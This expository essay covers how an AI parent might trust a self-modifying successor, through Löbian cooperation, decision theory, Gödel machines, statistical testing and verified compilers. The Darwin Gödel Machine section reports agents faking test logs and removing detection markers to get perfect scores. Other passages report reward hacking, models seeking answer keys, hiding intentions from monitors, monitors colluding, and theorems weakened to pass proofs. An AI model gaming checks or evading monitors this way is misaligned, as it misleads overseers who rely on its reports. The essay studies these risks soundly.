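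The program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will is called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Löb's theorem lets it cooperate with its copies. It can also cooperate with programs written quite differently, and no opponent can exploit it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues formalised games of this kind in about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of them written by Claude. They settled an open question about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect.

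Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, and it turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot loses because it treats the lack of a proof of bad behaviour as a reason for trust. A parent that accepted every successor it couldn't prove dangerous would make the same mistake.

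DupocBot may be unable to prove that some trustworthy programs will cooperate. If an opponent cooperates because its own search for a proof has failed, DupocBot has to prove that the search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than the search limit. For one opponent in their library, the result depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that no short proof leads to a contradiction.

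Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. When the programs could read one another's code in full, every population ended in complete cooperation. When they had only partial information, cooperation generally rose with the amount of information. This is good news for a parent and a successor with the same goal, but Duclaux and colleagues present it mainly as a warning. Many safety plans have one AI system watch another, and if each can read the other's code, they may find it easier to cooperate against the people who rely on them.

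### A theorem for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski has given up on the Löbian approach. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, he argues that probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof for each action. His theorem with Hsia and Rapoport is about when an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility would want to rewrite itself.

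Ordinary decision theories often give an agent reason to rewrite itself. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads stands to gain 45 dollars on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, so an ordinary agent refuses. An agent that foresees this would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it no longer has this reason to rewrite itself.

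One version, UDT 1.1, chooses the agent's responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's behaviour affects its payoff. They don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic, but its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent has to choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It earns 10 dollars for two greens, 5 dollars for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it would gain by rewriting itself to choose green. The theorem has to assume that such cases don't arise.

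Suppose the agent is considering an action m that rewrites one of its later responses to be r. Let m′ be an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. V(x) is the expected utility of doing x now, and V(x, y) is the expected utility of doing x now and y later. Below, x ranges over actions that don't rewrite the agent, and c stands for "whatever my decision rule picks later".

| Step | Why it holds |
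|---|---|
| V(m) = V(m′, r) | Fairness: forcing r is worth the same as being disposed to choose r anyway |
| V(m′, r) ≤ the highest V(x, y) | The highest value is at least as high as any other |
| The highest V(x, y) ≤ the highest V(x, c) | The agent expects its rule to do as well later as the best specific choice, and its choices to be coordinated |
| The highest V(x, c) = the highest V(x) | The agent knows that it will follow its rule |

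So an agent never does better by rewriting itself than by taking the best ordinary action. The agent doesn't have to know what it will do later, only that its decision rule will choose the action. An agent could learn this about itself by reading its own code, but a trained network has no comparable way to find out. The theorem doesn't rule out a rewrite that is exactly as good as leaving the code alone, so an indifferent agent might still make one.

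The argument depends most on its third step. Suppose an agent is certain today that 2 and 6 are right, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that tomorrow it will miscalculate and write a wrong pair. Forcing 2 and 6 now is worth 20 dollars and leaving the choice until tomorrow is worth only 9.80 dollars, so the agent would rather rewrite itself. The theorem assumes that the agent has no such doubts. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned follow-up, describes the assumption as logical omniscience, or knowing everything that follows from what one knows. No real agent has this ability, and an agent that did would have little need for a smarter successor.

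The theorem also assumes that a rewrite can change only one response and that rewrites always work. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski reports that a second paper drops the special class of rewrites and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* addresses the third step. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is too low by at most ε, then rewriting itself can look better by at most ε, because the other steps don't magnify the error. The follow-up shows that, for an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error tends to zero under further conditions. One version requires the agent to keep exploring its environment.

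An average error that tends to zero still allows rare large errors. If an agent makes a billion decisions and misjudges one rewrite of itself badly, the average barely changes, but that rewrite may have replaced its goal. Demski and colleagues also note that an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

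## The case for tested evidence in place of proof

A parent that can't prove its successor trustworthy could test it instead, as people do with most new software. Testing avoids the obstacle created by Löb's theorem, because the parent measures what the successor does without having to endorse its reasoning. It also works on trained networks that nobody can read. Two systems that work this way are named after an older design that required a proof for every change.

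### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs in a theory whose axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, its rewards and whatever its designers know about the environment. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved this:

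expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the code alone

Leaving the code alone lets the search continue, so the proof must show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. It must also account for every later rewrite that the new code will make. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best choice available at the time, provided the theory is consistent. But his conclusion requires the theory to be sound, since a consistent theory can still prove something false about utility.

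The machine can't prove that soundness for itself. Schmidhuber suggests it may easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the resulting rewrites are real improvements, and the machine can't prove this in general without the soundness schema.

Even without this problem, a system could not prove that most useful rewrites are improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to an agent built on a language model. The tool may help the agent or may confuse it, depending on how the model was trained and what tasks the agent gets. A proof would need axioms that predict how a model with billions of weights will respond to the new tool, and nobody has such axioms. Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof comes from a much simpler world, where the machine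 gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly and can prove that it should stop preparing and start pressing.

Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probability theory, so the machine can reason about an uncertain world. He also thinks Rice's theorem matters little to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, but says that people can't do much either when no proof exists. This last point is doubtful, because engineers try a new testing tool without proving that it will help, and keep it if the results improve.

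### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine automates this kind of trial. Zhang and colleagues started with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a short Python program that let it run commands and edit files. The model's weights stayed fixed while the Python code changed.

In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The edited agent then tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries more tasks, up to 200 for the strongest agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

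On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to edit single lines instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had never used. With that model, the original program solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. A two-week run cost about 22,000 dollars, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

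Two of the agents in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than the agents they were built from. A parent that required every successor to score higher would have rejected both, and their descendants, including the best agent, would not have been built. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of earlier agents and always built on the latest version, a bad edit made later improvements harder to find.

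*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by judging how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

### How an agent got a perfect score

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also sometimes cheated by writing a log of passing tests that they had never run, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped to build the system. The fake log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later assumed that its code had passed.

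Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this fault. They added special markers to the record of every real tool call, so that markers in the model's ordinary text would show it was imitating a tool call instead of making one. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another removed the markers, against instructions, and scored 2 after only two edits because the check could no longer detect imitated calls.

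The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw more cheating when it was visible. They caught this case because the system keeps a readable record of every edit. If the same change had been spread across a network's weights, they would have seen only the perfect score.

Scores can also mislead without cheating. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the success rate rose from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the full benchmark the best agent reached only 30.7 per cent. A search that keeps whichever agent does best on certain tasks will partly select for luck on those tasks.

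### A budget for mistakes

Luck becomes a serious problem over a long series of updates. Suppose a machine tests 100 useless changes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 per cent.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by setting one allowance for error, δ, and spreading it over all the tests the machine will ever run. Test number k may wrongly accept a change with a probability of at most δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5 per cent, the allowance runs down like this:

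| Test | Allowance for this test | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% |

However many tests the machine runs, their chances of wrongly accepting a change add up to less than 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the machine has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The tests don't have to be independent of one another, and the machine can use earlier results to choose what to try next.

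Wu and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts pictures into 100 classes. They trained three copies further at different learning rates, picked the most promising, and compared it with the current network on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of pictures. The new network alone was right on 3,941 draws, and the current one alone on 954. If the new network were no better, it would have at most a 50 per cent chance of being the right one on each of these 4,895 draws, and the chance of so lopsided a result would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. They adopted the new network because this was far below the 2.5 per cent threshold.

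The next candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better in development. On fresh draws it won 401 times and lost 405, so they kept the current network. To pass at the 0.83 per cent level, it would have needed about 438 wins out of 806, or about 451 if this had been the tenth test.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The machine settles on the candidate, the test and the allowance before it draws the test examples.
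- The draws are fresh and fairly represent the cases that the score is supposed to cover. In this experiment, those were the pictures in one fixed pool.
- The measure of success stays the same throughout.
- Every test uses up its allowance, even if the candidate fails.
- No candidate can alter the test, the examples or the record of the allowance.

The guarantee also has drawbacks. In a simulated task of tuning a numerical method, a machine that relied on a quick screening test accepted at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of runs. With the error budget, it accepted none in 2,000 runs but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 per cent test for each change also made no mistakes, with fewer evaluations than the budget required. In noisier simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from about 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented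 involved useless changes rather than harmful ones, and it rejected more good changes.

The shrinking allowance resembles the chain of ever weaker theories, but the machine can make up for it by collecting more data. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of test examples, n:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement, α is the allowance for this test, and β is the chance of missing the improvement. To have a 90 per cent chance of accepting a gain of 2 percentage points, the machine needs about 59,000 examples in the first test, 158,000 in the thousandth and 249,000 in the millionth. Wu and colleagues show that, in their simple yes-or-no model, a machine that never increases the number of examples will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever.

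Fallenstein argued that only formal proof could bring the risk per rewrite down to one in 100 billion. This is wrong for an average score, since a single test on pictures did far better than that. But Fallenstein was worried about corrupted goals, which an average score may not reveal.

### Room for a gate that sometimes refuses

In October 2026, Moser and colleagues published a theorem that sets a limit on any automatic test. Let J(p) be the true score of a program p, and let V be a gate that always stops and either accepts or rejects replacing p with q. They define two properties:

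- V is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

The paper proves that no computable gate has both properties. Its proof uses a candidate that runs the gate on its own code. The theorem holds for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to get alone, because a gate that rejects every update is sound and one that accepts every update is complete. The Gödel machine has a more useful sound gate, which accepts an update only if it comes with a valid proof, in a sound theory, that the update is an improvement.

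Such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every update the gate accepts by going through all possible proofs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding those to the list would give a complete list of improvements. No computer can produce a complete list, because it would reveal which programs run forever. As with Rice's theorem, though, the parent can do without the successors it fails to certify.

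The result about gates that make random choices covers only those that are right at least two-thirds of the time for every candidate. The statistical gate doesn't guarantee this, because it limits how often it wrongly accepts a change but not how often it rejects a good one. The theorem also doesn't cover gates that consult a person, because a person is not a computable procedure in the required sense.

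A gate can also accept updates that raise the test score but make the program worse overall. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test's time limit. It scores 0 on the test, although its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and breaks it on another. After five updates, the test score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Every update passes the gate without any cheating. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

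### Successors that behave differently after the test

The main objection to testing is that it only samples behaviour, and the successor may act differently when it matters. A successor that writes 2 and 6 to the registers until the end of 2030, and 3 and 5 after that, would pass any number of tests before the change. Someone reading the code could spot the line with the date, but nobody would know where to look for the same rule in a network's weights.

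Rare failures are also hard to rule out, even if the successor behaves the same way in tests and in use. Wu and colleagues point out that a system that makes no mistakes in 2,000 runs could still have a true error rate of about 0.19 per cent. At that rate, a successor that made a million decisions would get about 1,900 wrong. This may be acceptable if each mistake costs a few dollars, but not if one mistake could put the successor beyond anyone's control.

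Current models give reason to take the objection seriously. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews cases in which models got high scores in ways their developers didn't intend. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as ones where Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. A model that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but reports that they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

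Supporters of testing can reply that tests can improve too. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks. Unclear cases are harder, and using the judge to select successors may make its verdicts less reliable. Rogero notes that when developers train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. A long line of successors selected by the same judge might also come to hide their cheating.

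Proofs about the real world also rely on observation. The Gödel machine needs axioms about its environment, and if they are wrong, a valid proof can support a harmful rewrite. The parent's choice is therefore often between testing the successor and testing the assumptions behind a proof about it. The proof still has the clear advantage of covering every case its assumptions allow, including what the successor does after 2030.

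A parent can test whether a successor is useful, which it could almost never prove, and use proofs to protect the test. The statistical guarantee assumes that no candidate can alter the test or its records. The agent that removed the markers broke an assumption of this kind, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models went much further when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. A rule that forbids candidates to write to the test's files is much easier to state than one requiring them to be useful, and it resembles the memory rules that Necula and Lee's certificates enforced.

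## Why verified compilers do not meet the self-reference problem

Programmers have proved much more than memory rules about compilers, which are programs that write other programs. A compiler translates human-readable source code into machine code that a processor can run, and hardly anyone checks the machine code. A parent that writes its successor in readable code will probably need a compiler too. If the compiler mistranslates the source code, a proof about that code may not hold for the program that runs.

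Compiler writers are in a similar position to the parent, because they have to vouch for what a compiler will do with programs that don't exist yet. They have nevertheless proved compilers correct, including one that has translated its own source code, without running into Löb's theorem.

### What CompCert's theorem covers

*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler that translates a large subset of C into code for PowerPC processors, which are often used in aircraft. Leroy proved the compiler correct in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

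The theorem is about behaviour, meaning what someone outside the program could observe: its inputs and outputs, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". A C program goes wrong when it does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepts the source program S and translates it into C. S ⇓ B means that S has behaviour B. Leroy proved this for all S, C and B:

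If Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B, and B is not a way of going wrong, then C ⇓ B.

In the languages Leroy uses, a program always behaves the same way on the same inputs, so C has no behaviour other than B. If the source program never goes wrong, the compiled program does exactly what the source does.

If the source does go wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing. The compiler may, for example, delete a division by zero if the program never uses the result, and the compiled program then keeps running where the source would have crashed. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs, even all of them, so Leroy relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people care about.

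Most users want to know that the compiled program meets its specification. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives "print a prime number" as an example of a specification. A compiler that turned a program printing 7 into one printing 11 would preserve this specification but change the program's behaviour. CompCert preserves the behaviour, so it preserves every specification that rules out going wrong. If a parent proves that the source of its adding program never writes a wrong pair, it doesn't need a second proof for the compiled version.

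### One pass, step by step

CompCert compiles C to PowerPC code in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. If each pass preserves the program's behaviour, the whole compiler does too, so Leroy could prove the passes correct one at a time.

One pass decides where to keep a program's variables. A program may use any number of them, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast memory cells inside it. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at once. The short program below reads a number x and needs only one register, R. The table shows the values after each line when the input is 5:

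| Instruction | x | y | z | R | Value still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read x | 5 | – | – | 5 | x |
| y = x + 1 | 5 | 6 | – | 6 | y |
| z = y × 2 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 12 | z |
| Print z | 5 | 6 | 12 | 12 | None |

Leroy's proof compares the original program with the translated one as they run side by side. It uses a relation between their states that holds at the start and still holds after every step. The relation requires each live variable, meaning one whose current value the program may still read, to equal the register assigned to it. The two programs must also have reached the same point and have the same contents in memory. The relation doesn't require equality for every variable because that would fail on the second line, where x is still 5 but R has changed to 6. This mismatch is harmless because the program never reads x again.

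He then goes through the kinds of instruction, such as arithmetic, loading from memory and branching. For each kind, he shows that if the relation holds before both programs run the instruction, it holds afterwards, and both have produced the same output. In the third line, for example, y is live, so y and R are both 6. Doubling gives 12 in both programs, and the relation now holds for z. By induction on the number of steps, the relation holds throughout a run of any length. This argument, called a simulation proof, works for every program because it depends only on the kinds of instruction, and there are few of them.

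Choosing good registers is harder than checking the choice. Choosing them amounts to colouring a graph in which each variable is a dot, a line joins any two variables that can't share a register, and each register is a colour. Leroy used an existing method, written in ordinary code with no proof. A small checker, which he proved correct in Coq, then checks that no line joins two dots of the same colour and that two similar conditions hold. If the check fails, the compiler stops with an error.

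This technique is called translation validation. Leroy proves that an untrusted translator followed by a verified checker satisfies the same theorem as a verified compiler. Necula and Lee's kernel also left the hard search to untrusted code, but it checked proofs, while this checker only compares colours.

### What the proof cost, and where testers found bugs

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler itself made up 14 per cent of the lines, definitions of the languages 10 per cent, and proof 76 per cent. In Leroy's tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12 per cent slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard C compiler, at its second level of optimisation.

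*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes CompCert as the first formally verified optimising C compiler mature enough for industry. CompCert appeals to makers of aircraft software, who would otherwise turn off almost all optimisation to make certification easier. But when developers adapted seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, to compile with CompCert, the compiled kernel was too slow.

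*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared CompCert with ordinary compilers. The researchers spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program must have only one correct result, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and any dependence on 52 choices that C leaves to the compiler. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

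They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that the program treated 1 as larger. With optimisation turned off, GCC and LLVM still had 11 known bugs that produced wrong code.

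CompCert had bugs too, but not in the parts Leroy had proved correct. Six were in the unverified front end, which prepares the C text for the verified passes. One of these made a comparison come out false when it should always have been true. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, which the assembler rejected. Leroy had already listed the unverified parts and the formal descriptions of the source and target languages among the things users still had to trust.

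CompCert's developers responded by extending the verified part to cover some of the faulty front-end code. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had found no bugs that generated incorrect code, after about six years of processor time. The study is strong evidence that a proof prevents the bugs it is supposed to prevent, but only for the language features in Csmith's programs, which did not include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

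### A compiler that compiles itself

CompCert's theorem is about a function written in Coq's own language. To get a program that runs, Leroy had to convert the function into another language, Caml, and compile it with an unverified compiler. A mistake in either step could mean that the guarantee doesn't hold for the running program.

Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML*, closed this gap in 2014. CakeML is a programming language in the same family as Caml, and its compiler produces code for ordinary desktop processors. They defined the compiler as a function in the logic of the proof assistant HOL4, proved it correct and then applied it to its own source code. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, explains the method with three theorems. Let *compile* be the function in the logic, D the compiler's source code in CakeML, and M the low-level code that results:

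- **Correctness theorem:** for every program P, compile(P) behaves as P does.
- **Certificate theorem:** running D computes the function *compile*. A tool wrote D from the definition of the function and proved this automatically.
- **Bootstrapping theorem:** compile(D) = M. HOL4 proved this by working out the value of the function, much as it could work out that 3 × 4 = 12.

The correctness theorem holds for every program, including D, so M behaves as D does. The certificate theorem shows that D computes *compile*, so M does too, and the guarantee now covers low-level code instead of a function in the logic. A further verified translation turns M into machine code. The only earlier compiler involved was the one that built HOL4. This limits the scope for Ken Thompson's attack, in which a corrupted compiler corrupts the compilers it builds.

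The finished system also includes a parser and a type checker. Its final theorem is that the running machine either produces output that the language definition allows or stops because it has run out of memory.

A compiler that translates itself does not involve the self-reference behind Löb's theorem, because it treats D like any other program. The proof of the correctness theorem goes through the forms a program can take and the steps it can perform, and it would be the same if the compiler were never used to compile itself. Kumar's three theorems don't mention provability, so none of them refers to its own provability as the sentence L does in Löb's proof.

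With enough memory, M can also translate D again to produce another copy of M, which can do the same, for any number of generations. The same theorems cover every copy, and no generation needs a weaker logic than the one before. If the developers want a better compiler, they have to prove the correctness theorem for a new function, but they can use the same logic.

### Fixed behaviour and future proofs

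A parent that builds a compiler has to prove a different kind of statement from a parent whose successor acts on proofs:

- **Compiler:** for every program P, compile(P) behaves as P does.
- **Successor that acts on proofs:** for every pair b, if T proves that b is right, then b is right.

The statement about the compiler describes what one fixed program does with every possible input, and T can prove it by following the program's steps. The statement about the other successor is the soundness schema, which T can prove only for pairs it already proves right.

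A parent that builds a compiler therefore never has to prove that T is sound. People who rely on CakeML assume that HOL4's logic is sound, but they don't need HOL4 to prove it.

The successor that tries each pair and the one that searches for proofs have the same task, and the task's description doesn't mention proofs. But the parent can use arithmetic to show why the first program works, while the second works only because proofs in T are reliable. So the difference depends on more than the task. A successor is like a compiler if its parent can specify its task, and prove that it does the task, without assuming that everything the successor later proves is true.

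Leroy's method for choosing registers can move a successor into this group. If the successor still searches for proofs but checks the two numbers by adding and multiplying them before writing them, the parent no longer has to trust the search.

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a case closer to the self-reference problem. Axon is a compiler that Claude wrote in Lean under Rinard's supervision. Its optimisation passes are unverified, but each must supply a certificate with claims such as "at this point, x equals 7" or "x in the new program equals y in the old one". A checker examines the claims, and Lean has confirmed a proof that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the new program does only what the old one could do.

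That is a soundness theorem for a small proof system. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this theorem, because the certificates contain only limited claims about two programs, and Lean can prove much more than that. Löb's theorem would rule out a similar result for a checker that accepted any proof in Lean's logic. Verifying a whole proof assistant is also difficult in practice because, as *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out, a bug in a prover might allow a false proof that the prover has no bugs.

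Axon also shows that the untrusted part can use methods nobody had considered when the checker was written. Claude suggested a new rule for deciding which variables to keep in registers, which made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. Claude added and tested the rule in less than an hour. No proof had to change, and Rinard didn't read the code.

Such a checker needs something to compare each result with. For a compiler, this is the source program, which completely determines what the output should do. If a successor chooses its own projects, the checker has no similar text to compare those choices with.

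### How cheap these proofs have become

seL4, the kernel that ran too slowly under CompCert, has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof of its correctness, completed in 2009, ran to about 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including new tools and the kernel itself, and estimates that doing it again would take less than 10.

Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites a review of the project which found that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the kernel. He argues that language models could remove much of this work. Engineers have had to organise their proofs carefully so that they could repair them when the code changed, but this matters less if a model can do the repairs. Langley tried the idea by building a program in Lean that decompresses Zstandard files.

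Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, had Claude prove correct one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Coq's own language. Human experts had taken several months to prove a closely related pass. Using their proof as a template, Claude produced a longer one in about 96 hours. People gave guidance and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof. The new theorem covers only programs that stop. Claude found that the earlier argument about programs that run forever didn't carry over, and proved a counterexample.

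| Project | Lines of proof | Time for the project |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2009) | About 32,000 | 3 person-years |
| seL4 (2009) | About 200,000 | 25 person-years |
| One pass of CertiCoq (2026) | About 7,800 | 4 days |
| Axon (2026) | About 31,000 | 34 days |

CompCert and Axon have proofs of about the same length, but CompCert does more, since Axon's language has no procedures and only one-dimensional arrays. Claude's training data probably also included earlier verified compilers, as Rinard points out. Even so, one person supervised the whole Axon project and finished it in about a month, without checking the proofs by hand.

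The result extends beyond compilers. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that AI agents proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs, without expert help. Iris is public, so the model may have seen some of the original proofs. People had also already decided what to prove.

Programmers can also reuse proofs. Pancake, a language for writing device drivers, has a verified compiler that shares its later passes with CakeML's. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reports that Pancake's developers could reuse many of the existing proofs, and that the shared passes produce code for six kinds of processor.

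Some compiler proofs no longer need a person or a language model to guide them. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes a tool that takes the definition of a compiler for a language the tool has never handled and proves the compiler correct. An e-graph is a data structure that stores many equivalent ways of writing an expression. For example, it can record that x × 2 and x + x are equal without storing a second copy of every larger expression that contains one of them. This lets a program search through a huge number of rewrites.

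The tool handles compilers that work by making small changes to a program's form. In one of Chlipala's examples, the compiler changes the function square(x), which returns x × x, so that it takes a second function as an input and passes x × x to that function. The program still prints the same answer but is closer to what a processor can run. These compilers are for functional languages, where type rules exclude crashes at every stage. The tool doesn't handle compilers like GCC.

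### Theorems that a broken program would satisfy

Eisenach and colleagues warned that an agent could weaken a theorem that its code didn't satisfy. Claude sometimes weakened theorems about Axon when it struggled to prove them. At other times it added assumptions, or left part of a proof unfinished and explained why that was acceptable.

Andrews and Zhang (2026) encountered weak theorems on a much larger scale in *Formalizing CPython*. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. They had Claude copy its functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against real Python on at least 50,000 inputs, and prove something about it. By November 2026, the project had 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

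In the first attempt, a review rejected more than half of the functions it examined, although all the proofs were valid. A typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least 0, which also holds for a function that always crashes. A separate agent now reviews every function and checks whether a broken version could satisfy the same theorem. In one file, it accepted none of 142 functions in the first review and 135 by the fifth. So far, 4,071 functions have passed, and the project has covered about 16 per cent of CPython. The work also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory.

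These theorems are about the Lean copies, whereas CakeML's final theorem is about machine code. A copy may differ from the original in a case that nobody tested. For example, the copy of one text encoder was written as if the computer would always provide more memory when asked, so a result validly proved about the copy did not hold for real Python.

Axon's designers had a similar problem with the processor when the compiler used a register that Apple's operating system reserves. An ordinary test caught the mistake, but a correctness proof could easily have missed it because the formal model described the hardware and not the operating system.

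Leroy relied on testing to rule out a compiler that rejects every program. Rinard's Axon rules it out with an additional theorem that the compiler produces code for every well-formed program. Other omissions from a specification are harder to anticipate. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct in a version of Ada. One encoder worked for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. In another program, a key-derivation routine had a transposition error and still passed every check, because nobody had specified the property it violated.

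## What happens when a proof checker is verified in its own logic

A proof checker is a program too, and often a much shorter one than a compiler. A parent that has verified its compiler might go on to verify its checker, working in the same logic that the checker enforces. It would need two theorems. For every formula φ:

- If the checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ follows by the rules of the logic.
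- If φ follows by the rules of the logic, then φ is true.

The first theorem is about code and resembles the one about compilers. The parent can prove it by comparing the checker's steps with the rules. The second is the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves this schema for a formula only if it also proves the formula itself.

A checker can implement its logic correctly even if the logic proves false statements. Suppose a logic has 3 × 5 = 12 as an axiom. A programmer can write a checker for this logic and prove that it applies every rule as the designers intended. The checker will still accept a proof that 3 and 5 are the right numbers for two registers whose product must be 12.

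### HOL Light in HOL Light

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). Its kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, has only about 400 lines of code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light itself to describe that code in HOL, define what HOL formulas mean in terms of sets, and prove that the kernel's rules lead only from true formulas to true ones.

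To conclude that HOL is consistent, he also needed a model, which is a collection of sets in which all of HOL's axioms are true. By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove that it has one. Harrison proved two similar results instead:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
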